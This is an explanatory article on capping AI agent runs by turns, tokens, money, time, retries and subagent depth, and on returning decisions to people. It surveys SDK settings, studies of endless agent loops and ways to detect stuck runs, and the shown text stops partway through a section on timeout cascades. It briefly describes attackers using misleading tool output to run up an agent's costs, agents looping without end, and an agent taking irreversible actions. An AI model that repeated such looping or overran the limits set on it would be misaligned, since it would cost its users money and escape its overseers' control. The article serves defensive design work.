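# Hard limits on AI agent runs and the return of decisions to people

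## What an agent loop is and what it means to bound it

An AI agent is a large language model (a program that reads and writes text) that uses tools in a loop. The tools let it act, for example by running a command, searching files, changing a document or sending a message. In the loop, the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it has an answer or something stops it. Programmers adopted agents early. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that outside developers' agents took.

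Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps. A program that calls a language model several times, but in steps that programmers have laid out in code, is a "workflow". The article recommends agents for open-ended problems, where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take. This also makes it impossible to predict when an agent will finish, and the article notes that developers commonly add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of iterations, "to maintain control".

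A person can set such a maximum before the agent starts, measured in passes through the loop, money or time. If the agent reaches it, the program around the model stops the agent and a person decides what to do next. This arrangement is called bounded autonomy, although many writers use the phrase more broadly.

### One short task, turn by turn

In the developer documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic follows a small job through the loop. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file named auth.ts. (Tests are short programs that check whether other code behaves as it should.)

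1. The model asks to run the tests. They run, and the output comes back: three failures.
2. The model asks to read two files, the faulty code and its tests.
3. The model asks for an edit to the code and then for another run of the tests. All three pass.
4. The model asks for nothing. It writes a sentence reporting the fix, and the loop ends.

That makes four turns and five tool calls. A turn is one pass through the loop, in which the model responds and any tools it calls are executed. A tool call is a single request to act, and one turn can contain several. A run is everything from when the agent receives the task until it stops.

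Companies use the word "turn" in two ways. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, uses it for everything from a user's message to the final reply, which may include hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's study of autonomy uses it in much the same way. By this definition, the auth.ts job took one turn. The settings that cap turns in both companies' developer kits, however, count each pass through the loop as a turn.

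The model only produces text, some of which is a request in a fixed format. An ordinary program, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result. The glossary in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the harness's jobs as running the control loop, executing tools and managing turns. The harness also assembles the model's input, which the model receives as tokens, integers that each stand for a fragment of text. Bolin explains that Codex resends the whole conversation, including command output, on every pass, so the number of tokens the model has to read tends to grow during a run. Token use determines the cost of each response.

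An agent can also start another agent, called a subagent, to do part of its task. The subagent runs its own loop and, in Claude Code, returns only its final response to the agent that started it.

Reduced to essentials, a harness with a turn limit looks like this:

```
turns = 0
while turns < limit:
    response = model(conversation)
    turns = turns + 1
    if response contains no tool calls:
        return response            # the model has finished
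    results = run(tool calls)
    conversation = conversation + response + results
stop, and return the decision to a person
```

The model appears in one line. It can end the loop early by calling no tools, but its responses can't change the comparison on the second line.

### Bounded autonomy in the strict sense

Strictly speaking, autonomy is bounded when a person sets a limit before the run, something other than the model enforces that limit, and the decision returns to a person once the run reaches it. An arrangement that lacks any of these parts may still be useful, but it serves a different purpose.

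People set the limit before the run because they can judge the task calmly then, with no half-finished work to rescue and no plausible message from the agent saying it needs ten more turns. The budget is the amount the limit allows, whether in turns, tool calls, tokens, money or time. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of agents that fall into endless loops, lists maximum turns, timeouts, retry limits and spending budgets among the bounds in use. Widely used frameworks for building agents already include some of them.

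*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the strict sense of the term. Its design aims to stop attackers from running up an agent's bill with misleading tool output. A supervising program that the agent cannot alter, called the "host", gives each subtask one token allowance, and the agent cannot get another by retrying or making a new plan. When an allowance runs out, the host may try to resume the work from a separate, finite reserve, so the design is more about the fixed limit and its enforcement than about any person's decision.

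A hard limit, unlike an instruction, is enforced. A user can type "take no more than ten turns" into the request, or put it in the file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which surveys how people restrict agents, notes a weakness of such plain-language rules: they rely on the model to comply. The rule can also drop out of the conversation. When a long conversation approaches the most that the model can read at once, Claude Code replaces the older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early on may be lost. Summarizing the conversation does not affect a turn counter in the harness.

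A limit fires when the run reaches it and the harness stops the loop. The handback, the return of the decision to a person, does not follow automatically. The developer kit in OpenAI's *Running agents* raises an error in the calling program when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns. If that program shows the error to somebody, a person gets to decide. If it simply starts the agent again, every run has a ceiling and still nobody decides anything. (OpenAI uses the similar word "handoff" for the passing of work from one agent to another.)

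Small changes to the turn limit change the outcome of the auth.ts job. With a limit of two turns, the agent stops after reading the files but before changing anything. With a limit of three, it makes the edit and the tests pass, but the run ends with an error code and no report, so the user has to check whether the bug is fixed. With a limit of four, the run finishes without being cut off.

### What a hard limit is not

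Most runs end because the model stops calling tools and replies, and the reply can be a question. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for such stops in a sample of 500,000 stretches of Claude Code's work. The most common was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%) and clarifying a vague request (13%). The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that the model can to some extent recognize when it needs help. These stops probably come at better moments than a fixed step count would produce. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, and a model that doesn't recognize that it is stuck won't ask for help, while a hard limit will still stop it.

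An approval gate is a rule that an agent must get a person's consent before taking a particular kind of action. Claude Code's default settings require approval of each action, and OpenAI's documentation includes sample code that handles a human reviewer's refusal after a user asks an agent to delete the production database. Unlike a limit, which caps how much an agent does, a gate applies to certain kinds of action. An agent with permission to read files can reread the same ones for 500 turns without needing approval, and a turn limit would not stop an agent from deleting a database on its first turn.

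Tool restrictions are blunter than gates because the agent cannot get past them by asking. For example, Codex starts with network access off, and GitHub's Copilot command-line agent has settings that allow or deny particular tools. These restrictions do not limit how long a run lasts. When a rule in Claude Code blocks a tool call, the model receives a rejection message and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Trying a different approach may even make the run longer.

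A user can also interrupt Claude Code at any point in the loop, as the diagram in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* shows. In the company's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Unlike a manual interruption, a limit on turns or time would catch some of the cases in that second group even when nobody is watching.

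Anthropic's kit has separate settings for the turn limit, the spending limit, the tool rules and the approvals, and a developer can use all of them in a single run.

### Looser and older uses of the phrase

Companies often use "bounded autonomy" for any restriction on an agent. MongoDB's *The Case for Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a database company's pitch for the idea, applies it to agents that work "within carefully defined parameters", with examples ranging from human approval for a change of supplier to a spending cap on spare parts. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, use it for a design in which the model proposes actions and the company's own software checks permissions and validates each request before carrying it out, with optional human approval. In *VIVID* (2026), another enterprise system, it covers a check on the user's role and a screen where the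 user can replace the tool the model picked. These may all be sensible measures, but a buyer who reads "bounded autonomy" in a product description cannot tell from the phrase whether runs have a hard limit.

The term "bounded autonomy" also appeared earlier, in Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* (2024), the closing chapter of a book on AI in military systems. Schraagen modelled it on "bounded rationality", Herbert Simon's name for the limited capacity of human minds to solve complex problems. He argues that no system is fully autonomous, just as nobody is perfectly rational, because a system's capacity to function in its surroundings, work without help and govern itself is very limited compared with the variety of environments it would have to adapt to. In this sense every machine has bounded autonomy, whether or not anyone has chosen a limit for it.

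Schraagen's account resembles the modern one only in that people set the boundaries within which a weapon then operates. One of his cases is Phalanx, which defends ships against incoming threats. Operators set minimum and maximum values for properties such as angle of approach and speed, a person activates the system, and it then engages whatever fits the profile. These settings limit what Phalanx may shoot at, but they don't set a budget that returns the decision to a person once it is used up.

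### Where a limit sits among the levels of autonomy

Autonomy comes in degrees, and the most useful scale for placing a hard limit is in the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as something developers choose separately from how capable the agent is. Each of its five levels is defined by the role left to the user.

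| Level | User's role | How the work divides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do parts of the task; the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts; the user gives feedback and direction |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for blockers and for consent to consequential actions |
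| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything; the user has activity logs and an emergency off-switch |

The running example is an agent that researches and writes a report. At level 2 the agent finds an article behind a paywall and tells the user, who decides to skip it. At level 4 the agent asks for login details when it reaches a login screen and skips anything else it cannot open. At level 5 the agent keeps trying solutions, or changes its plan to avoid the obstacle, and the user can read about it afterwards.

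Feng, McDonald and Zhang also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that works all day unsupervised with only a calculator has high autonomy but low agency. An agent with many tools that keeps consulting its user has more agency and less autonomy. Restricting an agent's tools therefore reduces its agency, whereas a hard limit reduces its autonomy without changing its tools.

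The essay's scale makes the effect of limits on turns or spending easy to see, though the essay does not discuss such limits. Suppose a developer gives a level 5 agent a limit of 30 turns, which the user knows before the run begins. If the agent finishes on turn 12, the user remains an observer throughout. If it is still calling tools after turn 30, the harness stops it and the user becomes the decision-maker, who must choose whether to grant more turns, change the instructions, finish the job by hand or drop it.

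Neither of the top two levels of autonomy guarantees that control returns to the user. A level 4 agent calls on its user only when it recognises a blocker or a consequential action, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang list as an open question how an agent can reliably know when to seek approval. At level 5, the off-switch helps only if the user spots trouble in the logs in time. With a hard limit, the timing doesn't depend on the agent's judgement or the user's attention.

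A turn limit stops a run after a set number of turns, whatever state the work is in. A limit of 30 turns may stop the run between an edit and the test that would have checked it, and the person who has to decide what happens next may not have looked at the work since it started.

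## What a limit counts and what it misses

A turn can be one short reply or a batch of twenty commands, so a limit of 30 turns only loosely limits what an agent does and what it costs. Developers can also cap tool calls, tokens, money, time, retries and the depth to which agents start other agents. Each kind of limit still allows some runs that a person would have wanted to stop.

Barking Iguana's *Putting Brakes on an Autonomous Agent*, a teaching article for software developers, describes an invented example in which a finance team leaves an agent to check 300 supplier invoices overnight. The supplier's website starts returning errors, and the agent retries its request with slightly different parameters, about forty times per invoice. By morning it has sent 12,000 failed requests, run up a bill eleven times the usual size and checked no invoices. The harness has a turn limit, but the default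 is 75, so forty attempts on an invoice don't reach it.

### What each quantity controls

A turn limit caps how many times the harness can call the model in one run. An ordinary invoice in the story takes three or four tool calls, so the article proposes a limit of ten, which would have stopped each invoice's run after ten attempts instead of forty. But because the count restarts with every run, 300 runs could still send up to 3,000 failed requests. A turn limit also would not have kept the agent from opening scanned employment contracts, which were in the same storage area as the invoices.

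A limit on tool calls restricts activity more tightly than a limit on turns, because one turn can contain many calls. But it treats all calls alike, so a command that launches a script sending 10,000 requests to someone's server counts as one call.

A token limit counts the text the model reads and writes, so it reflects the growing length of the conversation, which a turn count ignores. It misses work done outside the model, such as a server that an agent rents with a few dozen tokens and that may then run for a month. Tokens are also a poor guide to cost because their price varies. In *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on agents that get stuck, a million tokens with one DeepSeek model cost $0.006 when the provider had them stored from an earlier request, $0.30 when they were new input and $1.20 when the model wrote them.

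A money limit allows for those differences, but a cheap model can loop for a long time at very little cost. In the same experiment, a fast decision model called Jev worked through 100 map-reading tasks for about 59 cents. On 61 of them, it looped until a limit of 100 actions stopped it. A $5 budget for the whole batch would not have stopped any of those loops.

A wall-clock limit caps elapsed time. It matters when a tool hangs, because an agent stuck on one command for hours uses no turns or tokens. The limit does little to restrict how much agents do before time runs out. One agent can delete a mailbox in under a minute, and ten running in parallel can spend ten times as much in an hour as one. Barking Iguana recommends separate time limits for each call and for the whole run, since a call that hangs for fifteen minutes and a run that lasts six hours need different remedies.

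A retry limit needs a rule for which attempts count as the same one. The invoice agent kept changing its parameters, so a counter that matched only identical requests would have stayed at one. Retries also multiply across layers. If the tool, the harness and the model each try three times, the supplier receives 27 requests. A retry limit also doesn't count calls that succeed, so it wouldn't stop an agent from sending a customer the same reminder forty times.

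A depth limit caps how many levels of subagents can form, but not how many subagents each agent starts. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* describes agent software in which subagents can nest five levels deep by default, and each agent can have five active children. If every agent used its full allowance, the tree would hold 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 subagents at once. The limit on children counts only active ones, so an agent can also start another whenever one finishes.

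These gaps are the reason for combining limits. The invoice run cost little per turn but was nearly endless, while another run might be short and very expensive. A cap on turns, time or money alone would miss one of the two.

### How the harness enforces the number

Anthropic's developer kit, the Claude Agent SDK, limits turns with `max_turns` and spending with `max_budget_usd`. Anthropic says that without limits, the agent loop runs until Claude finishes on its own, which can take a long time on an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase".

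The turn limit is more precise than the spending cap. The harness can refuse to begin a thirty-first turn, but it can add up spending only after each response, because the cost depends on token counts that arrive with the response. The response that reaches the cap still completes and counts towards the total, and any subagents running at that moment may spend a little more before they stop.

Suppose a developer sets a budget of $5.00 for a model that costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written (round prices for illustration, with no discount for stored text):

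1. The run has spent $4.95. That is below the cap, so the harness calls the model again.
2. The conversation has grown to 150,000 tokens, which cost $0.75 to read. The model writes 4,000 tokens, which cost $0.10. The total is now $5.80 and the limit fires.
3. Two subagents each finish a response costing $0.30 before they stop. The final total is $6.40, or 28% over the budget.

A developer who cannot spend more than $5.00 on this run would have to set the budget at about $3.55, leaving $1.45 for the last responses. Anthropic also advises leaving headroom but gives no figure.

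The dollar amount is an estimate. Anthropic says the kit normally computes it from a price table built into the installed version, so it can drift from the real bill when prices change or the kit does not recognize a model. The company tells developers not to charge customers or trigger financial decisions based on it. The result of a run also includes a token count named `usage`, which leaves out subagents and, when a run exceeds its budget, the response that crossed the limit. The total cost field includes both. A developer who calculates the cost from `usage` instead will conclude that an overspent run stayed within its budget.

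Subagents draw on the same budget as the agent that started them. Since version 2.1.217 of Claude Code, the harness refuses to start new subagents once spending reaches the cap, and it stops those still running in the background. The kit has separate caps on how deeply subagents nest and how many run at once. If a run reaches the cap on simultaneous subagents, the harness refuses the extra one and sends the model an error message, but the run continues. An example from Anthropic sets all three caps, with no nesting, at most five subagents at a time and a $5 budget. Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models, so Anthropic especially recommends the caps for it, even if the developer has also instructed it to delegate less.

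A subagent can also have its own turn limit. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, when a subagent reaches that limit, the harness returns its output marked as partial, and the main agent can resume the subagent. A model rather than a person therefore decides whether to grant more turns, which makes the shared budget the more dependable limit.

Some events reset a counter to zero. If a user sends a message while the agent is working, the harness may hold it in a queue. If the agent then reaches its turn limit, the harness moves on to the queued message and counts its turns from zero. With a limit of 30, one queued message allows up to 60 turns in total. Spending accumulates across messages, so a budget still applies after the turn count resets.

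But the budget also restarts when a user clears the conversation or an application resumes a saved session. The total reported for a resumed session includes earlier spending, but only new spending counts against the cap. An application that automatically resumes a session four times, with a $5 budget for each run, can spend $25 or slightly more while every limit works as documented. Resuming also reloads the whole conversation, so in the example above, the first response after resuming would cost 85 cents and exceed a 50-cent budget.

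OpenAI's Agents SDK also has a `max_turns` setting, which applies to a single run. If one agent passes the work to another, the harness continues the same loop, so the count does not reset. The count does reset when a user asks a follow-up question, because the application starts a new run to answer it. Developers can set a separate timeout on an individual tool, and an overrun can raise its own error.

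In LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, programmers lay out an agent as a graph. Each node does a piece of work, such as calling the model or running tools, and the connections between nodes determine what runs next. LangChain defines LangGraph's "recursion limit" as the number of super-steps that one run may execute, with a default of 25 in the JavaScript version. The limit does not measure how deeply agents are nested. A super-step is one tick of the program that schedules the nodes, and several tools can run during it.

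The unit confuses developers. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi asked LangChain's forum why a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls had stayed under a limit of 50. The answer was that each model call counts as one super-step, and so does each round of tool calls, however many tools the round includes. The whole run therefore took about 34 super-steps.

A plain agent uses two super-steps per model call, so a limit of 50 allows 25 model calls. If a developer later adds a node that runs before each call, perhaps to shorten the conversation, every pass takes three super-steps and the same limit allows only 16 calls. The forum reply recommended using LangChain's settings to cap model calls and tool calls directly, and keeping the recursion limit far above those caps as a guard against bugs.

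When a run exceeds the recursion limit, LangGraph raises an error. LangChain tells developers who see it unexpectedly that they probably have a cycle in their graph, but adds that a complex graph can reach the default limit without any fault. The error does not distinguish between the two cases. The sample code in LangChain's reference entry for the error, *GraphRecursionError*, sets the limit at 1,000. That may be right for a complex graph, but it also lets a buggy graph loop for far longer before the error is raised.

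### Loops that no limit covers

A limit helps only if it applies to the part of the program that repeats. *When Agents Do Not Stop* defines an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering model calls, tools or other agents without an effective stopping condition. Such a loop may well end, for example when the model finally gives a usable answer, but nothing in the program guarantees that it will.

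A limit keeps a program from repeating indefinitely only if it covers the path that repeats. For example, one agent might write a report and a second agent grade it, with the program sending poor reports back to be rewritten. The writing agent has a working limit of ten turns per attempt, but nothing caps the number of attempts, so the program can keep starting new ones. Either a cap on attempts or a budget for the whole program would cover the repeating path.

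The study's main example comes from bisheng, an open-source project, in code that connects it to models from the company Moonshot. Simplified, the code does this:

```
reason = none
while reason is none or reason == "tool_calls":
    response = model(conversation)
    reason = response.finish_reason
    for each tool call in response:
        if it is a web search:
            add the response and a tool message to the conversation
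        else:
            leave the inner loop
return response
```

Each response comes with a finish reason, a label that indicates why the model stopped writing. The value `tool_calls` means the response includes a tool request. On each pass, the program calls the model and reads this label. If the response requests a web search, the program adds to the conversation and sends the longer version back on the next pass. The loop ends only when a response has a different label, so the model's output determines whether the loop continues. The program has no cap on passes and no timeout.

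The instruction to leave the inner loop only ends the processing of that one response's tool calls. The label is still `tool_calls`, so the program calls the model again. The code also sits inside a component that the rest of the program uses as if it were a single model call, so a turn limit placed around that component would count the whole loop as one turn.

The study built a program called IAL-Scan to find such loops by reading source code without running it. It works in four stages:

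1. It translates each project into a common set of elements, including model calls, tool calls, loops, stored text and limits. Frameworks can create loops that do not look like loops in the code, so IAL-Scan includes descriptions of how eight of them behave.
2. It connects the elements in a graph and picks out closed circuits that an agent can enter and that repeat something costly or make the stored text grow.
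3. For each circuit, it works out what decides whether the circuit continues, and whether any limit constrains it. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a limit.
4. A language model, GPT-5.5, filters out likely false alarms.

The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public Python agent projects, which contained 33 million lines of code. The graph stage produced 340 candidates, and the language model cut them to 74. Two researchers inspected each of these and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The six false alarms were real loops with limits that IAL-Scan had failed to detect, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

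| What repeats | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected result | 17 |
| Tool calls | 16 |
| Conversation among several agents | 14 |
| Steps of a workflow | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the system | 7 |
| Runs, delegation or grading of other agents | 5 |

Many of these began as attempts to make the software more reliable. The LiteRAG program asks a model for a plan and, if it cannot interpret the reply, asks again, with no cap on the number of attempts. When an assistant that NVIDIA published for others to build on gets an empty reply, it adds the message "Respond with a real output." and tries again, so the conversation grows with every failure. Both programs work well as long as the model's next reply is good.

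The 47 projects are about 0.7% of those scanned, and the true share is probably higher. When the researchers checked alerts that two other methods raised and IAL-Scan did not, they found seven more failures. The filtering also varies, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures in three runs on the same 340 candidates. One of the other methods, asking OpenAI's Codex to inspect each project, found 50 of the 68 but timed out or hit an error on 75 of 264 projects. That comparison favours IAL-Scan, because IAL-Scan had already found candidates in all 264.

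IAL-Scan reads only Python code written for the eight frameworks, and it has trouble with custom schedulers and with stopping rules that depend on outside systems or on the meaning of a text. It also misses runs that make no progress for reasons that don't appear in the source code. For example, an agent may waste 30 turns rereading the same three files even though its loop has a proper 30-turn limit.

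### Detecting that a run is stuck

A harness can also look for signs that the work has stalled. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests checking whether the last three outputs or file states are identical, or whether an agent's edits are shrinking towards nothing. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent whose harness catches a stuck loop within three repetitions by comparing fingerprints, short codes that match when the content matches. The same harness pushes the agent to continue if it tries to finish with items left on its to-do list, which is one reason to keep the harness's iteration limit.

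Yu and colleagues tested repetition as a signal in three sets of text games: household chores, map reading and cooking. Jev, the fast model, chose each action from a list, and their harness, LoopRoute, counted how often Jev took each action in the same game state. Counting actions alone would have been misleading, because repeating an action can make sense after something has changed, as when a programmer reruns tests after an edit. LoopRoute also had to leave the step number and the history out of its description of the state, because they change on every step even when the agent is repeating itself.

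One household task was to put a cooled tomato in the microwave. Jev put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. When it proposed to examine the closed microwave for the third time in the same state, the harness blocked the action and let a large language model choose the next two actions. That model took the tomato out, and Jev finished the task on step 34. Without help, Jev used up all 100 steps.

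Repetition was a strong sign of failure when Jev worked alone. In the following figures, calculated from the researchers' counts, a run is repeating if Jev took the same action in the same state at least three times.

| Game | Solved, among runs that repeated | Solved, among runs that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 14 of 44 | 90 of 90 |
| Map reading | 3 of 64 | 36 of 36 |
| Cooking | 7 of 51 | 47 of 49 |

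A harness that stopped each run at that point would have caught 135 of the 137 failures, many of them early. In the failed map-reading runs, 88% of the steps were repeats. Stopping there would also have ended 24 of the 197 runs that went on to succeed, which is why Yu and colleagues use repetition as a cue for help and not as proof of failure. Outside games, an agent that checks every minute whether a long job has finished is right to send the same request many times, even though it keeps getting the same answer.

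The timing of the help seems to matter as well as the amount. When Jev got about the same number of language-model actions at random moments, it solved 74 of the 100 map-reading tasks, compared with 99 under LoopRoute, and 75 of the cooking games, compared with 86. The comparison is not clean, because LoopRoute also allowed two helped actions in a row and the random version allowed only one. Jev's own confidence was less useful for deciding when to help. On the household tasks, also calling for help when Jev reported low confidence raised requests to the language model from 230 to 399, but Jev still solved 127 of 134 tasks.

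An agent can also fail without repeating itself. In another version of the map-reading test, the harness, without using a language model, blocked repeated actions and made Jev choose something else. Steps beyond the repetition threshold fell from 5,462 to about 40, but Jev still solved only 62 of the 100 tasks. In the other 38, it took new actions that did not lead to the goal. Such runs contain almost no repetition for a check to detect, but a step limit still ends them.

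Neither method catches a fatal mistake that happens only once. In the cooking games, some actions ruin an ingredient for good. GPT-6 Astra solved all 100 games when it chose every action itself, but only 83 when Jev played and GPT-6 Astra stepped in at repetitions. All 17 failures followed an irreversible action by Jev, and none of those runs reached the 100-step limit. Yu and colleagues conclude that preventing such losses requires a check before the action.

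This method is also easier to apply to the games than it would be to most work. The games report their state in a few fields, such as location and inventory, and the researchers still had to define it separately for each game. A coding agent's harness would have to decide whether two test reports are the same if they differ only in the time printed at the top. A counter doesn't require that judgement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* ranks the detection of stalled runs as the most important safety mechanism after the hard cap. LoopRoute needed its cap too. With a DeepSeek model as the helper, seven household runs went through 8 to 13 rounds of help without success before the limit of 100 actions ended them.

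## How to choose the number before the run

Someone chose the 100-action limit that ended those household runs. A good limit depends on how often similar runs have succeeded by a given point and on what a success is worth.

### The stopping rule

Divide a run into blocks of, say, ten turns. Before each block, going on makes sense if the block will probably earn more than it costs:

```
go on while
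(chance of success in the next block) x (value of a success) > (cost of the block)
```

The chance refers only to runs that are still unfinished at that point. The rule leaves out money already spent, because stopping will not recover it. *TUMIX* (2025), a system in which several agents refine their answers over successive rounds, uses nearly the same formula. It stops at the first round whose expected gain no longer exceeds its added cost, using a factor that converts cost into accuracy.

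In an invented example, a company has records of 100 past runs on similar tasks, each allowed to continue to turn 50 unless it succeeded sooner. Thirty had succeeded by turn 10, 48 by turn 20, 56 by turn 30, 59 by turn 40 and 60 by turn 50. Ten turns cost $2 and a success is worth $20.

| Turns | Runs still going | Successes in the block | Chance of success | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
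| 1–10 | 100 | 30 | 30.0% | $6.00 |
| 11–20 | 70 | 18 | 25.7% | $5.14 |
| 21–30 | 52 | 8 | 15.4% | $3.08 |
| 31–40 | 44 | 3 | 6.8% | $1.36 |
| 41–50 | 41 | 1 | 2.4% | $0.49 |

The cap should be 30 turns, because the first three blocks each earn more than $2 and the fourth does not. Adding up all 100 runs gives the same answer. With a cap of 30, the company gains $1,120 from 56 successes and pays $444 for the turns, which leaves $676. A cap of 20 leaves $620 and a cap of 40 leaves $648.

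Suppose each handback also costs $15 of a person's time. A success in the next block then brings in $20 and saves $15, so it is worth $35. The fourth block now earns $2.39 and the fifth 85 cents, so the cap moves to 40. Expensive handbacks are therefore a reason to set a looser limit, but they also take up nearly all the profit, leaving $33 per 100 runs.

Not counting handback costs, a cap ten turns too high loses the company only $28 per 100 runs, while a cap of 10 loses it $276. The small loss from a high cap is reassuring, because there are few records where the decision is close. Three of 44 runs succeeded in the fourth block, so the true chance of success there could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 19%, and the block breaks even at 10%. A hundred runs are too few to tell whether a cap of 30 or 40 is better, but they are enough to show that 10 is too low.

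### When one block ahead is not far enough

Looking one block ahead is enough when each block has a lower chance of success than the last and costs at least as much. If the next block isn't worth its cost, no later block is either, so going further can't make up the loss. The chance tends to fall partly because easy tasks finish early, so by turn 40 most of the remaining runs are on hard tasks, even if the agent works as well as it did at the start.

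The shortcut fails when the chance of success rises at first. Suppose it is 2% in the first ten turns, while the agent reads the code, 5% in the next ten and 40% in the ten after that. The first ten turns earn 40 cents on average and cost $2, so under the rule no run would start. But a run capped at 30 turns earns, on average, about $3 more than it costs.

Coding agents often look more like this second case. They are usually evaluated on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real tasks from open-source Python projects, with tests to check whether an agent's patch (its change to the code) works. Gao and Peng (2025), in *More with Less*, ran three models on 100 of these tasks with no turn limit. With Claude 4 Sonnet, a quarter of the runs had ended by turn 44, half by turn 52 and three quarters by turn 64, so few can have succeeded in the first ten turns. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond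 Resolution Rates*, found that agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks. One built on Claude Opus 4.5 waited about nine steps on average.

The remedy is to subtract the costs from the earnings for each possible cap, as in the $676 calculation, and pick the cap with the highest result. This works whether the chance rises or falls.

The cost of a block also rises during a run, because the model rereads a growing conversation. In the coding runs that *TurnCost* (2026) analyzed, cost grew as the number of turns to the power 1.23, so twice as many turns cost about 2.3 times as much. If the invented company's costs grew at that rate, and the first 30 turns still cost $6, turns 31 to 40 would cost about $2.55. That is more than the $2.39 those turns earn once handbacks are counted, so the cap would go back to 30.

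*TurnCost* took its runs from a collection that excludes any run the harness cut short, even if the resulting patch worked. Many companies have a similar gap in their records. If every past run stopped at turn 30, a company can't know how many would have succeeded by turn 40. It can estimate this by occasionally letting a small random sample of runs continue past the limit.

### Long runs and failed runs

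Failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, compared the two on SWE-bench Verified and another selection of tasks, SWE-bench Lite. Failed runs by the coding agent SWE-agent were 12.6% longer on Lite and 18.5% longer on Verified. For OpenHands, another coding agent, they were 31.0% and 82.5% longer. Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same pattern in 9,374 runs on Verified by 19 agents, with every agent's failed runs longer by between 14.0% and 111.9%. The 55 tasks that no agent solved, out of 500, took up 12.4% of all the computing.

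Task difficulty alone could explain why longer runs fail more often, because hard tasks take longer whether or not the agent succeeds, and agents fail more often on them. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a cap would mostly cut waste. To control for difficulty, Mehtiyev and Assunção compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. On these tasks the pattern reversed, with successful agents taking 44.0 steps on average and failed ones 39.6, so a tight cap would tend to stop the agents that were going to succeed.

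The agents that succeeded in that comparison may simply have been better ones that read and tested more. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared runs of the same agent on the same task. They ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks and ranked each set of four runs by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then leveled off, while in the expensive runs the agents viewed and edited the same files more often. This is better evidence that late spending adds little accuracy, although it doesn't show where to set the cap.

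Average lengths also don't show how often runs still going at turn 40 succeed soon afterwards, which is what the rule depends on. On Verified, the longest successful OpenHands run took 295 steps and the longest failed one took 297, counting each thought, action and result as a step. Failed runs can be much longer on average even when long runs succeed often enough to be worth continuing.

A cap would also save less than the full 12.4%, because it would save only the computing that came after it. The 55 unsolved tasks made up 11% of the benchmark, so they used only slightly more than their share of computing. A person couldn't easily have known to skip them, either. Twelve of them needed changes to ten lines or fewer in a single file, and human annotators had estimated that each of the twelve would take less than an hour.

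### Repeated attempts

The clearest evidence of falling returns comes from models that repeatedly try to fix the same code. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, gave 18 models short programming problems and let them try again whenever their code failed its tests. They described the usefulness of each further attempt with an exponential curve:

```
E(t) = E0 x e^(-λt)
```

E0 is the share of problems the model solves at first, t is the number of debugging attempts since then, and λ (lambda) is how fast effectiveness falls. Effectiveness halves every ln 2 / λ attempts. For the model Qwen2.5-Coder, λ was 0.46, so effectiveness halved every one and a half attempts and had fallen by 80% after three and a half. Most models lost 60–80% within two or three attempts. In earlier research that Adnan and Kuhn summarize, a debugging program called LDB made up to 20 attempts, and the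 last 15 together added only 2.4%.

Most of these models are small or old by current standards, and the problems are much shorter than real software tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 94% of them on its first try, which left too few failures to fit a curve. The numbers probably don't carry over to current agents, but the method may, because an attempt (an edit followed by a test) is a more natural block than ten turns. A run may need 40 turns of reading before its first attempt, but after that, the chance of success on each further attempt is more likely to fall steadily.

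The decline may also come from the conversation rather than the task. When progress slowed, Adnan and Kuhn cleared the conversation and gave the model only the original problem, and report that a well-timed fresh start can restore its effectiveness. A developer choosing a limit should therefore compare another attempt with a new run as well as with giving up, because two runs of three attempts may solve more than one run of six.

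### A timeout that hands the task to a stronger model

When a run reaches its limit, the task can also pass to a stronger model before any person sees it. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, simulated this with recorded runs on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, tried each task first. If it ran out of time or its patch failed the tests, GLM-4.7, about twelve times as large, started from scratch.

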